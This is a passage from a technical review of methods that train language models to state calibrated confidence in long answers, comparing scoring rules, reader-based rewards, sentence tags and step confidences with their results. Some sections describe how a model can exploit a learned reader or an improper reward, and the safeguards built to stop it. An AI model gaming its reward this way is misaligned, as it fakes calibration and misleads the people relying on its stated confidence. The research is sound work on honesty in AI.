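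The reward is the log score, ln f, where f is the probability the reader gave to the right answer. The paper's appendix includes sample paragraphs from the finished model. The log scores below assume that a reader takes the percentages in these paragraphs at face value.

| Right answer | Probability in the paragraph | Log score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Treasure Island* | 75% | −0.29 |
| Silencer (what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns) | 25%, behind the Maxim gun at 50% | −1.39 |
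| Rag GTPases (the proteins needed for one kind of cell signaling) | 10%, behind a wrong answer at 70% | −2.30 |
| Any answer that the paragraph doesn't mention | 0, raised to 0.01% | −9.21 |

The last row uses a probability floor of 0.0001 to avoid an infinite penalty. In the third row, the model's favorite answer was wrong, so a grade for accuracy would be zero. Under the log score, mentioning the right answer at 10% earns 6.9 points more than leaving it out, so the model has a strong reason to list its alternatives.

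Strict propriety needs careful interpretation here because a trivia question has one right answer, so its true distribution puts 100% on that answer. Only a model that conveyed full confidence in the right answer to every question could reach the maximum score. Like Brier's forecaster who couldn't tell the rainy occasions apart, a model that can't do this scores best by conveying a confidence equal to the share of similar questions it answers correctly.

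### Safeguards on the reward

The forecaster judges each candidate separately, so nothing forces the probabilities to add up to 1, and the log score depends only on the one given to the right answer. A model could exploit this by writing paragraphs that lead the reader to give every candidate 99%. The full reward therefore includes a penalty:

reward = ln f − λ × |1 − sum of all the probabilities| + C

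Suppose two candidates are equally likely, so the honest forecast gives 0.5 to each. Raising both to 1 adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the log score whichever candidate is right, but the probabilities now sum to 2 and the penalty is λ. The reward would rise by 0.19 with λ = 0.5, but it falls by 4.31 with λ = 5, the value used in training. Band and colleagues prove that any λ above 1 makes the reward strictly proper, mainly by showing that multiplying every probability by Z raises the log score by ln Z, which is never more than Z − 1, while the penalty for a sum of Z is λ(Z − 1).

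The constant C, also set to 5, is added to every paragraph's reward. It can't change which paragraph has the highest reward, but the paper reports that it reduced reward hacking, presumably through some interaction with the training algorithm (PPO).

A learned reader also makes mistakes, and a model trained against it for a long time tends to exploit them. The reward therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, equal to 0.1 times the natural logarithm of how much more probable the paragraph has become. A paragraph that is now ten times as probable is penalized by 0.23, about as much as the log score deducts for stating 60% when 90% would be honest. The penalty keeps the text similar to the paragraphs the reader was trained on. It also means that the total reward isn't exactly proper, since an accurate confidence statement can score lower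 than an inaccurate one if the starting model rarely wrote it.

Band and colleagues chose their final model from the five saved versions with the highest rewards, picking the one with the lowest ECE as measured with Claude instead of the learned reader. This gives some protection against choosing a version whose reward was high only because it exploited the learned reader.

### Results on quiz and science questions

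The main comparison is with a Llama 2 7B model trained for factuality. It received the same amount of reinforcement learning on the same TriviaQA questions, with a reward for correct answers. Neither model trained on the *Jeopardy!* quiz show questions, SciQ (science exam questions), or BioASQ (biomedical questions written by experts). Each cell gives accuracy, then the reader's ECE.

| Test | Trained for factuality | Summaries only | Summaries, then log score |
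| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA, simulated reader | 63.33%, 0.367 | 60.98%, 0.166 | 64.74%, 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.62%, 0.404 | 57.44%, 0.163 | 60.12%, 0.116 |
| Jeopardy, simulated reader | 64.05%, 0.359 | 62.46%, 0.162 | 65.73%, 0.088 |
| SciQ, simulated reader | 56.11%, 0.439 | 54.87%, 0.313 | 56.85%, 0.213 |
| BioASQ, simulated reader | 38.04%, 0.620 | 38.53%, 0.389 | 38.89%, 0.342 |

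Much of the large gap in ECE between the factuality model and the log-score model follows from how the evaluation treats text without hedges. Band and colleagues assigned 100% confidence to every unhedged answer, so the factuality model's ECE is its error rate. The assumption is reasonable, since human readers told to take the text literally gave such answers nearly the same confidence (correlation 0.993). Still, a model could get a lower ECE than this baseline by attaching "63%" to every answer. Plots of accuracy against confidence show that the log-score model did better than that and used a wide range of confidences, although the paper reports no AUROC or other single figure for discrimination.

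Comparisons with other hedging models are more informative. Reinforcement learning cut the ECE on TriviaQA from 0.166 to 0.108 and raised accuracy by 3.8 points, while training for factuality raised accuracy by only 2.2 points over its own starting model. The log score should increase accuracy, because a model gets a higher expected score when it knows the answer than when it honestly reports 60% confidence. Having Claude summarize eight fresh samples for every test question gave an ECE of 0.112, so the model trained with reinforcement learning achieved similar calibration in one pass, without the eight samples or a larger model.

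GPT-4 was far more accurate on TriviaQA, at 78.00%, with an ECE of 0.220. Asking it to state probabilities hardly changed the ECE (0.212). Giving it eight examples of hedged summaries lowered the ECE to 0.119, about the same as that of the much weaker Llama model. A model can evidently get many answers wrong and still convey fairly well how likely its answers are to be right.

The results are weaker on unfamiliar subjects. On BioASQ, where the model answers 39% of questions correctly, the ECE is 0.342, which means that stated confidence differs from actual accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. GPT-4 with the hedged examples did better, with an ECE of 0.281.

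### Biographies, claim by claim

Because quiz questions test only one fact per paragraph, Band and colleagues also asked the same models for short biographies of 500 people from Wikipedia, a task none of the models had trained on. Claude 2 split each biography into claims, dropped the subjective ones and checked the rest against Wikipedia. It copied any stated percentages and converted hedging words to percentages using a short list of equivalents from a study of human readers.

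The model trained for factuality got 39.86% of its claims right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.601. The model trained only on summaries had an accuracy of 44.49% and an ECE of 0.301. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy to 46.77% and lowered the ECE to 0.266. The higher accuracy comes partly from a larger share of less precise claims. GPT-4, writing without hedges, had an accuracy of 71.84% and an ECE of 0.282.

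The paper prints two biographies of Rory Byrne, a designer of Formula One cars. One, from the factuality model, states without hedging that he is British, was born in 1949, joined the Williams team in 1981 and left it for Ferrari in 1994. The other, from the model trained with the log score, gives a 75% chance that he was a chief designer for "Ferrari and McLaren", a 50% chance that he designed cars for teams such as Williams, Benetton and Lotus, and a 90% chance that he won design awards including "the prestigious Loeb Award". It also contains the phrase "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland".

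Byrne is South African, so the hedge about his birthplace doesn't help a reader, who would divide all the probability between two wrong countries. The claim with the highest confidence includes a Loeb Award, although the best-known award of that name is for business journalism. The 75% covers both Ferrari and McLaren, but of the two, Byrne worked only for Ferrari. The hedged version still gives a reader far more reason to check the details than the fluent list of dates does, and the ECE figures suggest that this holds across the 500 biographies.

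### One question for each paragraph

The training data probably explains the weak spots in the Byrne biography. The reward for each training paragraph depended on a single question, which the prompt nearly gave away. For example, a prompt about "the classic book" with the boy in the apple barrel makes it clear that the title matters, so the model offers three titles with percentages. Its claims about the plot then affect the reward only if they change the reader's forecast of the title.

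In another published sample, the model states inconsistent confidence in claims that the reward did not test. Asked to write about the type of creature that a tanager is, the model says it believes a tanager is a bird, which is the quiz answer. It then gives a 75% chance that tanagers are brightly colored and says it is 50% sure that they are known for their song, but it ends the paragraph by saying it is "certain that tanagers are colorful, songbirds". A reward that tested color or song would penalize at least one of those statements, but this one tested only the type of creature.

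Claims outside the question can still improve if accurate hedging generalizes from one sentence to others. The biographies are the best evidence that it partly does. Reinforcement learning lowered the ECE by 35% on TriviaQA and by 12% on the biographies, so the effect carried over but was much smaller. Most of the improvement on biographies came earlier, from imitating the summaries, in which every claim had a confidence based on its own frequency.

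This limit comes from the data, since the definition allows any number of questions about the same answer. *KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026), a science-news metric, shows what a fuller set might look like. It uses six multiple-choice questions for each of 30 research topics, some answered directly by the source and others requiring an inference from it. The score is the rise in a reader's accuracy after reading an article. Because it counts "I don't know" as wrong, it gives a model no reason to hedge, but log scores on the same six questions would give it one.

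### Readers told to ignore what they know

Claude is instructed to disregard outside knowledge because, if it already knows that the book is *Treasure Island*, it can answer correctly after reading an empty paragraph, and the writer would get undeserved credit. It is unclear whether language models can follow such an instruction. Soós and colleagues had 30 undergraduates answer questions before and after reading, and tried to reproduce their answers with a language model. When simply prompted to answer, the model was far more accurate than the students and never chose "I don't know". Giving it a student's persona had little effect. Its answers came closer to the students' when it had to answer from a short memory of the text and spread probabilities over the options, including "I don't know". Even then, its answers before reading were too accurate, and its share of correct answers differed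 from the students' by 15 percentage points on average.

The two-part reader limits this problem because a candidate must appear in the paragraph to get any probability. But the forecaster could still give a candidate that it recognizes as right more probability than the paragraph supports. A writer that gave the right answer a 30% probability would then get credit as if it had given 50%.

Real readers also use what they already know, and they should. A motor-racing fan who knows where Byrne comes from will discount the whole paragraph, while someone who vaguely remembers the novel will raise the 75% for *Treasure Island*. Probabilities that are calibrated for a reader with no background may not be calibrated for either of them. They would need to combine the model's evidence with their own, and a percentage alone doesn't show how much of the model's evidence they already have.

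The human study tested a narrower ability than its name suggests. The crowdworkers saw the correct answer along with the paragraph, and reported how much confidence the paragraph expressed in its top answer and whether that answer was right. Their instructions were to read literally, with percentages as examples. Band and colleagues chose 15 of 117 workers through two rounds of tests, then dropped five whose agreement with Claude had fallen sharply. So the similar ECE figures for human and simulated readers are not very surprising. Their disagreement on individual paragraphs is more surprising. For the final model, the correlation between human and Claude confidence was only 0.626, compared with 0.886 between workers.

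The trained model wrote many of its hedges in words, but it usually gave its confidence in the quiz answer as a percentage, which readers hardly need to interpret. Band and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest studying whether people and language models understand vaguer wording in the same way. Until that is studied, their human results show mainly that people can find and copy a number from a paragraph. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which rewrites short answers so that their wording carries the right confidence, replaces the single reader with a panel of three open models that each judge the expressed confidence three times. It also compares the panel with human ratings. A panel should reduce the effect of any one model's quirks, but not of errors that all three share.

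### When the reader makes mistakes

Wu and Hartline's *ElicitationGPT* (2024), a study of peer grading, specifies more exactly what a text reader must get right. A language model turns instructors' reviews of homework into a list of points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. It then reads a student's review of the same homework and records whether the student agrees, disagrees or says nothing on each point. A numerical proper scoring rule converts these records into a score. Wu and Hartline prove that an accurate review is the student's best strategy if the language model reads perfectly. They say it is unclear whether the scheme is still proper if the model reverses some answers.

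*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds that a poor list of points does no such damage. As long as the model reads each review correctly, honest reporting still maximizes the expected score, whichever points the model asks about. In long answers too, a badly chosen question leaves some claims without any reward for accuracy, while a misreading rewards the wrong confidence. The reader is therefore the part of the design to worry about most, and Band and colleagues could check it only against another language model and ten people.

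Peer grading also treats silence more gently. If a review doesn't mention the base case, Lu and colleagues score it as if the student had stated how often the base case is correct in general. The student gains nothing by making up an opinion. In the design for long answers, an answer that the paragraph leaves out gets almost no probability, however plausible it would have seemed beforehand, because the reader has set aside all background knowledge. This pushes the model to name candidates, which is useful when it has some idea and less so when it has none. (The peer-grading scheme has its own gap. Its theory allows for hedges such as "likely correct", but the reviews in the data either took a side or were silent, so it has not faced real hedges.)

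### Later work with simulated readers

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) developed a related method, *LACIE*, at about the same time. A speaker model answers trivia questions, and a simulated listener decides whether to accept each answer. Training favors accepted answers that are right over accepted answers that are wrong. After training, the models' expressed confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, and the models abstained more often. But accepting an answer is a yes-or-no decision, like carrying the umbrella in the previous section, so the reward gives the speaker less reason to distinguish 75% confidence from 95%.

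The closest successor is CalibRAG, a system for answers based on retrieved documents. In *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024) list three drawbacks of the original method. It requires fine-tuning three language models (the writer and both parts of the reader), it relies on PPO, which can be unstable, and it can't be applied directly to answers that draw on retrieved documents. CalibRAG doesn't fine-tune the writer. Instead, a simulated user reads guidance based on a document and answers the question ten times. A separate model is trained with the log score to predict the share of correct answers from the request and the document, before the guidance is written.

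The system then uses the document with the highest predicted chance of success and shows the user that chance. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, it had an accuracy of 42.37% and an ECE of 0.106. When a language model ranked the documents instead, and its ranking scores were treated as confidence, accuracy was 38.52% and ECE was 0.248. The system is simpler to train and seems to work well when the question is known in advance. But it gives the user one number for the whole text and no hedges on individual claims, so it loses the advantage that the reader originally offered for long answers.

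Other work has changed how the text expresses doubt. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrites an uncertain claim as a less specific one instead of attaching a probability. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object that confidence expressed in prose is hard for software to extract and evaluate. Their method uses no reader. The model puts a confidence number after every sentence, and a checker can compare that number with the sentence's accuracy even if nobody would have thought to ask about it.

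## Scoring a confidence number attached to each statement

The direct design uses a scoring rule to compare the model's confidence number for each statement with a checker's verdict on that statement, without a reader. The claims about the tanager's color and song would therefore have counted toward the score too.

### How LoVeC scores a sentence

In LoVeC, presented at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026, Zhang and colleagues prompt the model to end each sentence with a whole number from 0 (likely incorrect) to 10 (very likely correct). In one published answer, about a rare neurological disease called stiff person syndrome, the model gives 8 to a correct sentence about muscle stiffness and spasms, 4 to the false claim that a lack of dopamine causes the disease, and 2 to the false claim that doctors treat it with antibiotics. The scores are less helpful in another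 answer, about a US Supreme Court ruling on expert evidence. The model gives 8 to the false claim that the ruling handed evaluation of such evidence to a panel of scientific advisors, and three sentences later gives 10 to the correct claim that the trial judge is the gatekeeper.

The checker is a language model that reads each sentence alongside Wikipedia pages or search results and rates its accuracy from 0 to 10. A sentence with minor errors gets 7 to 9, and an even mix of right and wrong details gets 4 to 6. Dividing by ten gives an outcome y that can be a fraction, and the sentence earns

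y ln c + (1 − y) ln(1 − c)

This is the log score when y is 0 or 1. The reward for the answer is the average of its sentences' scores, after some rescaling. Because the formula is linear in y, the same proof as before shows that if y can be a fraction, the best c is the average rating that sentences of that kind receive.

That average can differ from the probability that the whole sentence is true. Suppose the imaginary novelist's biography says in one sentence that she grew up in Porto (90% likely), was born in 1949 (60%) and studied law (60%). On average, 70% of these claims are right, so a checker that rates the sentence by its share of correct details trains the model to write 7. But if the claims are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 32%. In *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe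 the same ambiguity for whole answers, where a single figure of x% can mean either that the model is x% sure that everything is right or that it is sure that x% is right. They propose stating a probability for every level of correctness, which is clearer but would be a lot to print after each sentence.

Unlike the formula, the published code rescales the log score to a maximum of 10 and raises it to the power 1.5 (keeping the sign), so a perfect tag earns 31.6 points. It also adds an accuracy bonus of up to 1.5 points and subtracts 30 points for a malformed tag. The accuracy bonus is small enough that Tan and colleagues list LoVeC among the methods that treat accuracy as secondary.

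Raising a proper score to a power can make it improper. For a sentence that is 90% likely to be true, the best confidence under the stretched score is about 92%. This is harmless here because the tags come in steps of ten percentage points, and 9 is still the best tag. When only a limited set of values is allowed, the best report is one of the two values on either side of the true probability, as Tan and colleagues show for well-designed rewards. It is not necessarily the nearer one. Under LoVeC's code, 10 beats 9 only if a sentence is more than about 98.5% likely to be true, because a false sentence tagged 10 loses so many points.

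### The online and preference-pair versions

Both versions of LoVeC start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce answers whose tags are the checker's ratings. This teaches the format, but the model may treat the tags as unrelated words. Zhang and colleagues ranked the tags by how probable each model made them after a correct sentence about King's College, Cambridge. The top tags were 10, 0, 1 and 4, in that order, for the model with only supervised fine-tuning, and 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 0 for the model after online reinforcement learning. The orders differ because the log score used in reinforcement learning penalizes a 9 much less than a 0 when the sentence is true, while supervised fine-tuning treats every wrong tag alike.

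The online version uses GRPO, which compares several answers to the same request. A frozen copy of the model, supplied with evidence, rates each sentence during training because calling GPT-4o to do this would have cost too much.

The other version uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse. To build each pair, Zhang and colleagues took an untagged answer from the original model and had GPT-4o rate its sentences. Both answers in the pair contain those same sentences, which are tagged with GPT-4o's ratings in the better answer and with random wrong ratings in the worse one.

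This version does not use a proper scoring rule. Suppose the checker gives a rating of 10 to 60% of one kind of sentence and 0 to the rest. A tag of 6 would get the highest average log score, but the better answers in the pairs never contain a 6. They contain 10 more often than 0, so a model that always writes its most probable tag could learn to write 10. The results show little sign of this, perhaps because the checker rates many partly correct sentences in the middle of the scale.

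### Tagging a fixed text

A model that writes its own answer can improve its calibration by writing different sentences. To test the tagging alone, Zhang and colleagues also had each method assign confidence to the same sentences, written by the original model. They call this test iterative tagging. The LoVeC model receives the request, the earlier sentences with the tags it gave them, and the next sentence, and produces only the next tag.

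Hiding the earlier tags made the results worse. For the online version, the rank correlation between tags and ratings fell from 57.0 to 43.0, on a scale where 100 means that both rank the sentences identically. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier tags help the model focus on the current sentence. A simpler explanation is that the training inputs always included earlier tags, so inputs without them were unfamiliar to the model.

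### Results against LUQ

The main comparison is with LUQ, an earlier method from some of the same researchers. LUQ generates several answers to the same request and measures confidence by how much they agree. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the fixed-text test. Each cell gives the calibration error, then the rank correlation, both multiplied by 100. WildHallu contains requests about topics from real chatbot conversations, Bios is about people, and PopQA covers people, cities, films and companies. LoVeC was trained only on WildHallu, using requests outside the test set.

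| Method | WildHallu | Bios | PopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LUQ | 21.5, 56.8 | 29.5, 63.8 | 23.2, 62.5 |
| Untrained model | 6.0, 9.1 | 24.1, 1.2 | 23.7, 4.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 15.2, 51.1 | 25.8, 56.0 | 25.9, 52.7 |
| LoVeC, online | 2.5, 57.0 | 4.2, 64.7 | 6.2, 62.8 |
| LoVeC, preference pairs | 5.0, 60.4 | 7.3, 65.6 | 1.7, 63.1 |

The calibration error is ECE-M, a version of ECE that Huang and colleagues designed for answers that can be partly right. It measures the error separately at each level of correctness and weights the levels by how often they occur.

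On WildHallu, the untrained model has a calibration error of 6.0, far below LUQ's 21.5, but its rank correlation is only 9.1, so its tags hardly separate accurate sentences from inaccurate ones. The model that put 60% on all ten claims about the novelist would show the same pattern. On Bios and PopQA, the untrained model's error is about 24 and its rank correlation is still close to zero. Zhang and colleagues' results on short TriviaQA questions are similar to those on WildHallu. The model with only supervised fine-tuning had the lowest ECE of their three models (2.0), but its AUROC was 56.3, not far above chance. The two LoVeC versions had ECEs of 6.3 and 6.9 and AUROCs of 69.2 and 71.2.

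LoVeC's advantage over LUQ is almost entirely in calibration. The online version's rank correlation is less than one point higher than LUQ's on every dataset. LUQ's scores measure agreement and were not fitted to the checker's ratings, while LoVeC trained on thousands of them. Fitting a simple conversion from LUQ's scores to observed accuracy might close much of the calibration gap without changing the ranking. Training on labels doesn't by itself explain LoVeC's results, though. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to judge whether sentences were true and used its probability of "true" as the confidence. Its calibration errors were between 12.0 and 21.7 and its rank correlations between 39.8 and 47.5, worse than either version of LoVeC.

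With Gemma-2-9B, another open model, LoVeC also answered 792 test requests about 20 times faster than LUQ, which has to generate extra answers and compare them. Those extra answers contain information that the tags miss. Averaging LUQ's score with the tags that the preference-trained Llama model put in its own answers raised the rank correlation on Bios from 67.4 to 72.5, but it also raised the calibration error from 6.1 to 18.0. On PopQA, LUQ was better calibrated than the online LoVeC version of Gemma, with a calibration error of 15.1 compared with 18.1.

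Zhang and colleagues tested other rewards for the online version on WildHallu. The log score gave a calibration error of 2.5, compared with 8.7 for the squared gap and 10.8 for the absolute gap. They credit the log score's success partly to its being a proper scoring rule. The squared gap is also proper, so the log score's harsher penalty for confident errors better explains its lead over the squared gap. The absolute gap rewards exaggeration, but it harmed calibration less than one might expect. It favors the median outcome, which can fall in the middle of the scale instead of at 0 or 1 when ratings are graded.

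### Separating the number from the claim

*Think Through Uncertainty* scores individual claims. The model reasons privately, lists its claims with a confidence for each, and then writes the answer from that list. VeriScore checks every claim by searching for evidence. Scoring claims individually removes the ambiguity of a sentence that is 70% right, but it exposes a problem with comparing whole answers during training.

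Suppose a model's claims on some topic are right 60% of the time, and it writes two answers of ten claims each. In the first, eight claims happen to be right, and the model states 90% confidence for all ten. In the second, six are right, and it states 60% for all ten. The first answer's Brier scores add up to −1.7 and the second's to −2.4, so GRPO makes the first answer more probable, including its inflated confidence numbers. Over enough answers the luck averages out and stating 60% earns the higher average score, but each comparison depends more on which claims were right than on how well the model stated its confidence.

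*Think Through Uncertainty* reports this problem in practice. Training Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on a form of the Brier score alone left the AUROC on FactBench, a set of difficult factual requests, almost unchanged (0.605 before and 0.602 after), though the ECE improved from 0.157 to 0.136. The researchers also trained on preference pairs. To make a pair, they took the answer with the worst Brier score out of four and had a larger model correct its confidence without changing the claims, so the two answers differ only in the confidence and the reasoning behind it. The larger model gave high confidence to supported claims, about 0.5 to claims where the search was inconclusive, and nearly 0 to unsupported claims. Training on these pairs improved discrimination more, raising the AUROC to 0.648, but left the ECE at 0.159.

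The comparison is somewhat unfair to proper scoring. The GRPO test used a Brier score that gave extra weight to whichever label was rarer, so that the many true claims would not outweigh the false ones. Weights that depend on the outcome make the score improper. If 80% of claims are true, a model scores best under these weights by reporting about 50% confidence in a claim that is 80% likely to be true. GRPO with the ordinary Brier score did only slightly better (an AUROC of up to 0.620), but that reward also gave credit for correct claims.

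GRPO greatly improved the confidence numbers in LoVeC's online version. On WildHallu, it cut the calibration error from 15.2 with supervised fine-tuning to 2.5 and raised the rank correlation from 51.1 to 57.0. The two projects differ in scoring rule, checker and length of training, so it is hard to say why one succeeded and the other struggled. In both, GRPO improved calibration more than discrimination.

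### When only the final answer has a label

Checking every claim takes a lot of work, and in a mathematical solution it is hard even to define a correct step. Wu and colleagues tried to avoid labeling claims at all in the January 2026 version of their work. Their model, built on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, first reasons privately and then writes a solution in steps. After training, it gives each step a confidence between 0 and 1 and a short explanation of any doubt. The private reasoning gets no confidence numbers because the model might correctly note there that an earlier line was wrong, and it is unclear whether confidence should then be high or low.

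The only training label is whether the final answer is right. The training procedure combines the step confidences into one number for the whole solution and scores that number with the Brier-type reward that Wu and colleagues derived by averaging over thresholds. They tried two ways of combining the confidences.

The first way to combine the confidences for individual steps is to multiply them. This is correct if errors in different steps are independent and the final answer is right exactly when every step is. Ten steps at 80% each then give a confidence of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, for the solution.

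The second method uses the lowest confidence given to any step as the confidence in the whole solution. To give a solution 11%, the model must give at least one step 11%, which encourages it to single out the step most likely to be wrong.

In either case, the reward is proper for the combined number but not for the confidence in each step, because many sets of step confidences combine to give the same number. If solutions of a certain kind reach the right answer 10.7% of the time, the average reward is highest for any set of ten confidences that combines to 0.107.

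| Confidence in the ten steps | Product | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% for all ten | 0.107 | 0.80 |
| 64% for five, 100% for five | 0.107 | 0.64 |
| 10.7% for one, 100% for nine | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| 10.7% for all ten | almost 0 | 0.107 |

With the product, the first three rows earn the same reward whether the final answer is right or wrong, so the model could lower its confidence in any one of the ten steps, or in all of them equally. With the minimum, the last two rows earn the same reward, although one gives full confidence to nine steps and the other gives low confidence to all ten.

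The product can also penalize a model for stating accurate confidence in each step, because errors tend to cluster. Suppose that each solution has ten steps, that 10.7% of solutions have no errors, and that on average half the steps in the rest are wrong. A typical step is then right about 55% of the time, but ten steps at 55% multiply to only 0.3%. The model gets a better score by stating 80% for every step, because ten steps at 80% multiply to 10.7%. Wu and colleagues observed that confidence in the whole solution could be well calibrated while confidence in each step was too high.

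Using the minimum creates a different bias, because the lowest step confidence has to reflect the doubt about the entire solution. If ten steps each have an independent 80% chance of being right, each should get 80%, but the reward is highest when one of them gets 11%, the chance that all ten are right. That number is accurate for the step only if all the doubt about the solution comes from it.

Wu and colleagues found a related problem when they tried reading confidence from the critic, the part of the PPO training algorithm that predicts the final reward as the solution unfolds. The critic's prediction fell when the solution ran into a contradiction, not at the earlier step that caused it. The critic was predicting whether the solution would succeed, and a mistake not yet noticed may barely change that prediction.

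### Claim-level results on BeyondAIME

Wu and colleagues tested the models on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. They used GPT-5 to judge the individual steps, for evaluation only, and measured calibration error with a smoothed form of ECE. The larger models, which were current at the time, stated their confidence when prompted, without extra training.

| Model | Steps judged correct | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier loss |
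| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 55.8% | 0.617 | 0.456 | 0.419 |
| Trained with product | 49.7% | 0.741 | 0.311 | 0.305 |
| Trained with minimum | 53.7% | 0.788 | 0.258 | 0.251 |
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 0.601 | 0.210 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3-max | 88.9% | 0.717 | 0.132 | 0.106 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 89.1% | 0.719 | 0.130 | 0.104 |

(The Brier loss is the average squared gap, so lower is better.)

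The small model clearly learned something about its steps from labels on final answers alone. The minimum raised the AUROC from 0.617 to 0.788, higher than all the larger models in the comparison. It also scored best on how much the ratio of right to wrong claims improves when the model may withhold some of them, with 0.301 on a log scale against 0.019 for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

The calibration errors of Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-max were about half that of the better small model. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' high accuracy. These models state high confidence for nearly every step, which is usually justified because about 89% of their steps are correct. The Brier losses support this explanation. Gemini's loss was 0.104, only slightly lower than the 0.109 it would have received by stating 100% for every step.

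On the same check, the small model does worse than a constant forecast. Stating 53.7% for every step would have given a Brier loss of about 0.249, slightly better than the 0.251 of the version trained with the minimum. The version trained with the product lost by a wider margin (0.305 against 0.250). Both versions can rank their steps usefully, but someone who took their percentages literally would do no better than by assuming that each step had an average chance of being right.

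The results are much better for whole solutions, which the reward did score. The product gave a Brier loss of 0.166, compared with about 0.237 for a constant forecast. It also beat the minimum (0.194), reversing the order seen for individual steps. A model trained to give a single confidence for the solution did slightly better still, at 0.161.

The steps can be large because the reward doesn't require the model to divide its solution finely. In one published solution from the model trained with the minimum, the first tagged step contains the entire derivation, from setting up the equations to the final number, with 100% confidence. In the second step, the model states that the first is correct, also with 100% confidence. In the third, it discusses how to interpret the question, with 95% confidence. A single confidence number for a whole derivation cannot help a reader find the mistake in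 it.

### Units, labels and costs

The designs differ in what they score and how many verdicts they need. The last column of the table assumes an answer with ten claims in five sentences.

| Design | What the score compares | Verdicts per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Band and colleagues | A reader's forecast with the answer to a question | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Each sentence's tag with a rating from 0 to 10 | 5 |
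| *Think Through Uncertainty* | Each claim's confidence with a search result | 10 |
| Wu and colleagues | A combination of all the confidences with the final answer | 1 |

"70%" has its ordinary meaning, the chance that the statement is true, only when it is attached to a single claim. Single claims also take the most work. Someone has to split the answer into claims, each claim needs its own search, and *Think Through Uncertainty* uses a 70-billion-parameter model to rewrite the confidence in its training pairs. Its trained model must also list claims before it writes the answer.

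Attaching a confidence number to each sentence is a reasonable compromise. The model needs only a few extra symbols per sentence, and a checker can rate each sentence without splitting it up. Zhang and colleagues used about 1,500 hours of GPU time for the whole project and trained fewer than 1% of each model's parameters. GPT-4o's ratings correlated well with those of human annotators (0.88), but the method can also be used without them. When Llama-3-8B rated the sentences for its own preference pairs, the calibration error on the fixed-text test rose from 5.0 to 9.8, and the rank correlation fell from 60.4 to 58.0, still slightly above LUQ's 56.8.

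Giving each answer a single verdict takes the least work, but Band and colleagues and Wu and colleagues use that verdict in different ways. When a reader is involved, asking more questions would test more claims. The correctness of a final answer is evidence about every step that led to it, but doesn't show which step was wrong. Scoring the final answer also requires a task that has one, such as a mathematics problem. The novelist's biography has no final answer. If her birth year is wrong, the name of her first novel may still be right, and no last line of the biography depends on both.

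## Turning words such as "likely" into probabilities

The Brier and log scores need a numerical confidence c for each claim. A model can supply one by writing "8" or "70%" after a sentence, but most hedges in ordinary prose don't include a number. To score "she was probably born in 1949", someone must first decide what probability "probably" stands for, and that decision becomes part of the reward. If the designer chooses 75%, the model learns to write "probably" for claims that are true about three times in four. If the designer chooses 60%, the model learns to use the word for less certain claims.

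### What people take the words to mean

Sherman Kent, while at the CIA, used surveys to make the first systematic study of the probabilities people attach to words such as "likely". Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) note in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* that a much later survey of 123 people, reached through social media, found largely the same meanings. The averages seem stable, but individuals differ a great deal.

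"Possible" is the hardest of these words to turn into a probability. People use and interpret it for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%, according to the studies reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025). Part of the spread comes from two incompatible readings. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reports that in the 20 studies Mosteller and Youtz pooled in 1990, some people put "possible" near zero and others near 50%. Presumably the first group takes it to mean "it can't be ruled out" and the second "it could go either way".

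Estimates for "likely" are more consistent. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined several studies into a table of 115 phrases. In a 1967 study, the mean for "likely" was 72%. In a 1982 study, the middle half of the answers ranged from 55% to 85%. The combined value is about 66%, based on 2,227 ratings.

Their table draws partly on a 2022 meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues, which has become a common reference for work on language models. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses the same meta-analysis to divide the whole probability scale into nine ranges, with one phrase for each. Band and colleagues used an older list from a 1990 study by Wallsten. The three sets of values agree fairly well on "likely" and poorly on "possible".

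| Values used by | "unlikely" | "possible" | "likely" | "almost impossible" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Band and colleagues | 15% | 30% | 75% | 5% |
| Duan and colleagues | 20% | 46% | 66% | 8% |
| Eikema and colleagues | 20–30% | 40–55% | 55–70% | 10–20% |

Whether a model looks calibrated can depend on the choice of table. If 46% of the claims that a model calls "possible" are true, the model is almost perfectly calibrated according to the second row but underconfident by 16 points according to the first. In the third row, the phrases have to cover the scale without gaps, so "almost impossible" is assigned to the range between 10% and 20%. People usually use that phrase for lower probabilities.

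Context also affects the probability people assign to an expression. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which people read the same expression as a higher probability when the event was a common one. Severity has a similar effect. In one study, "possible" suggested a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two were equally prevalent. One explanation is that people soften bad news out of politeness, and listeners know this and correct for it. A long medical answer may well mention both conditions, and a fixed number for "possible" can't be right for both.

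### How models read the same words

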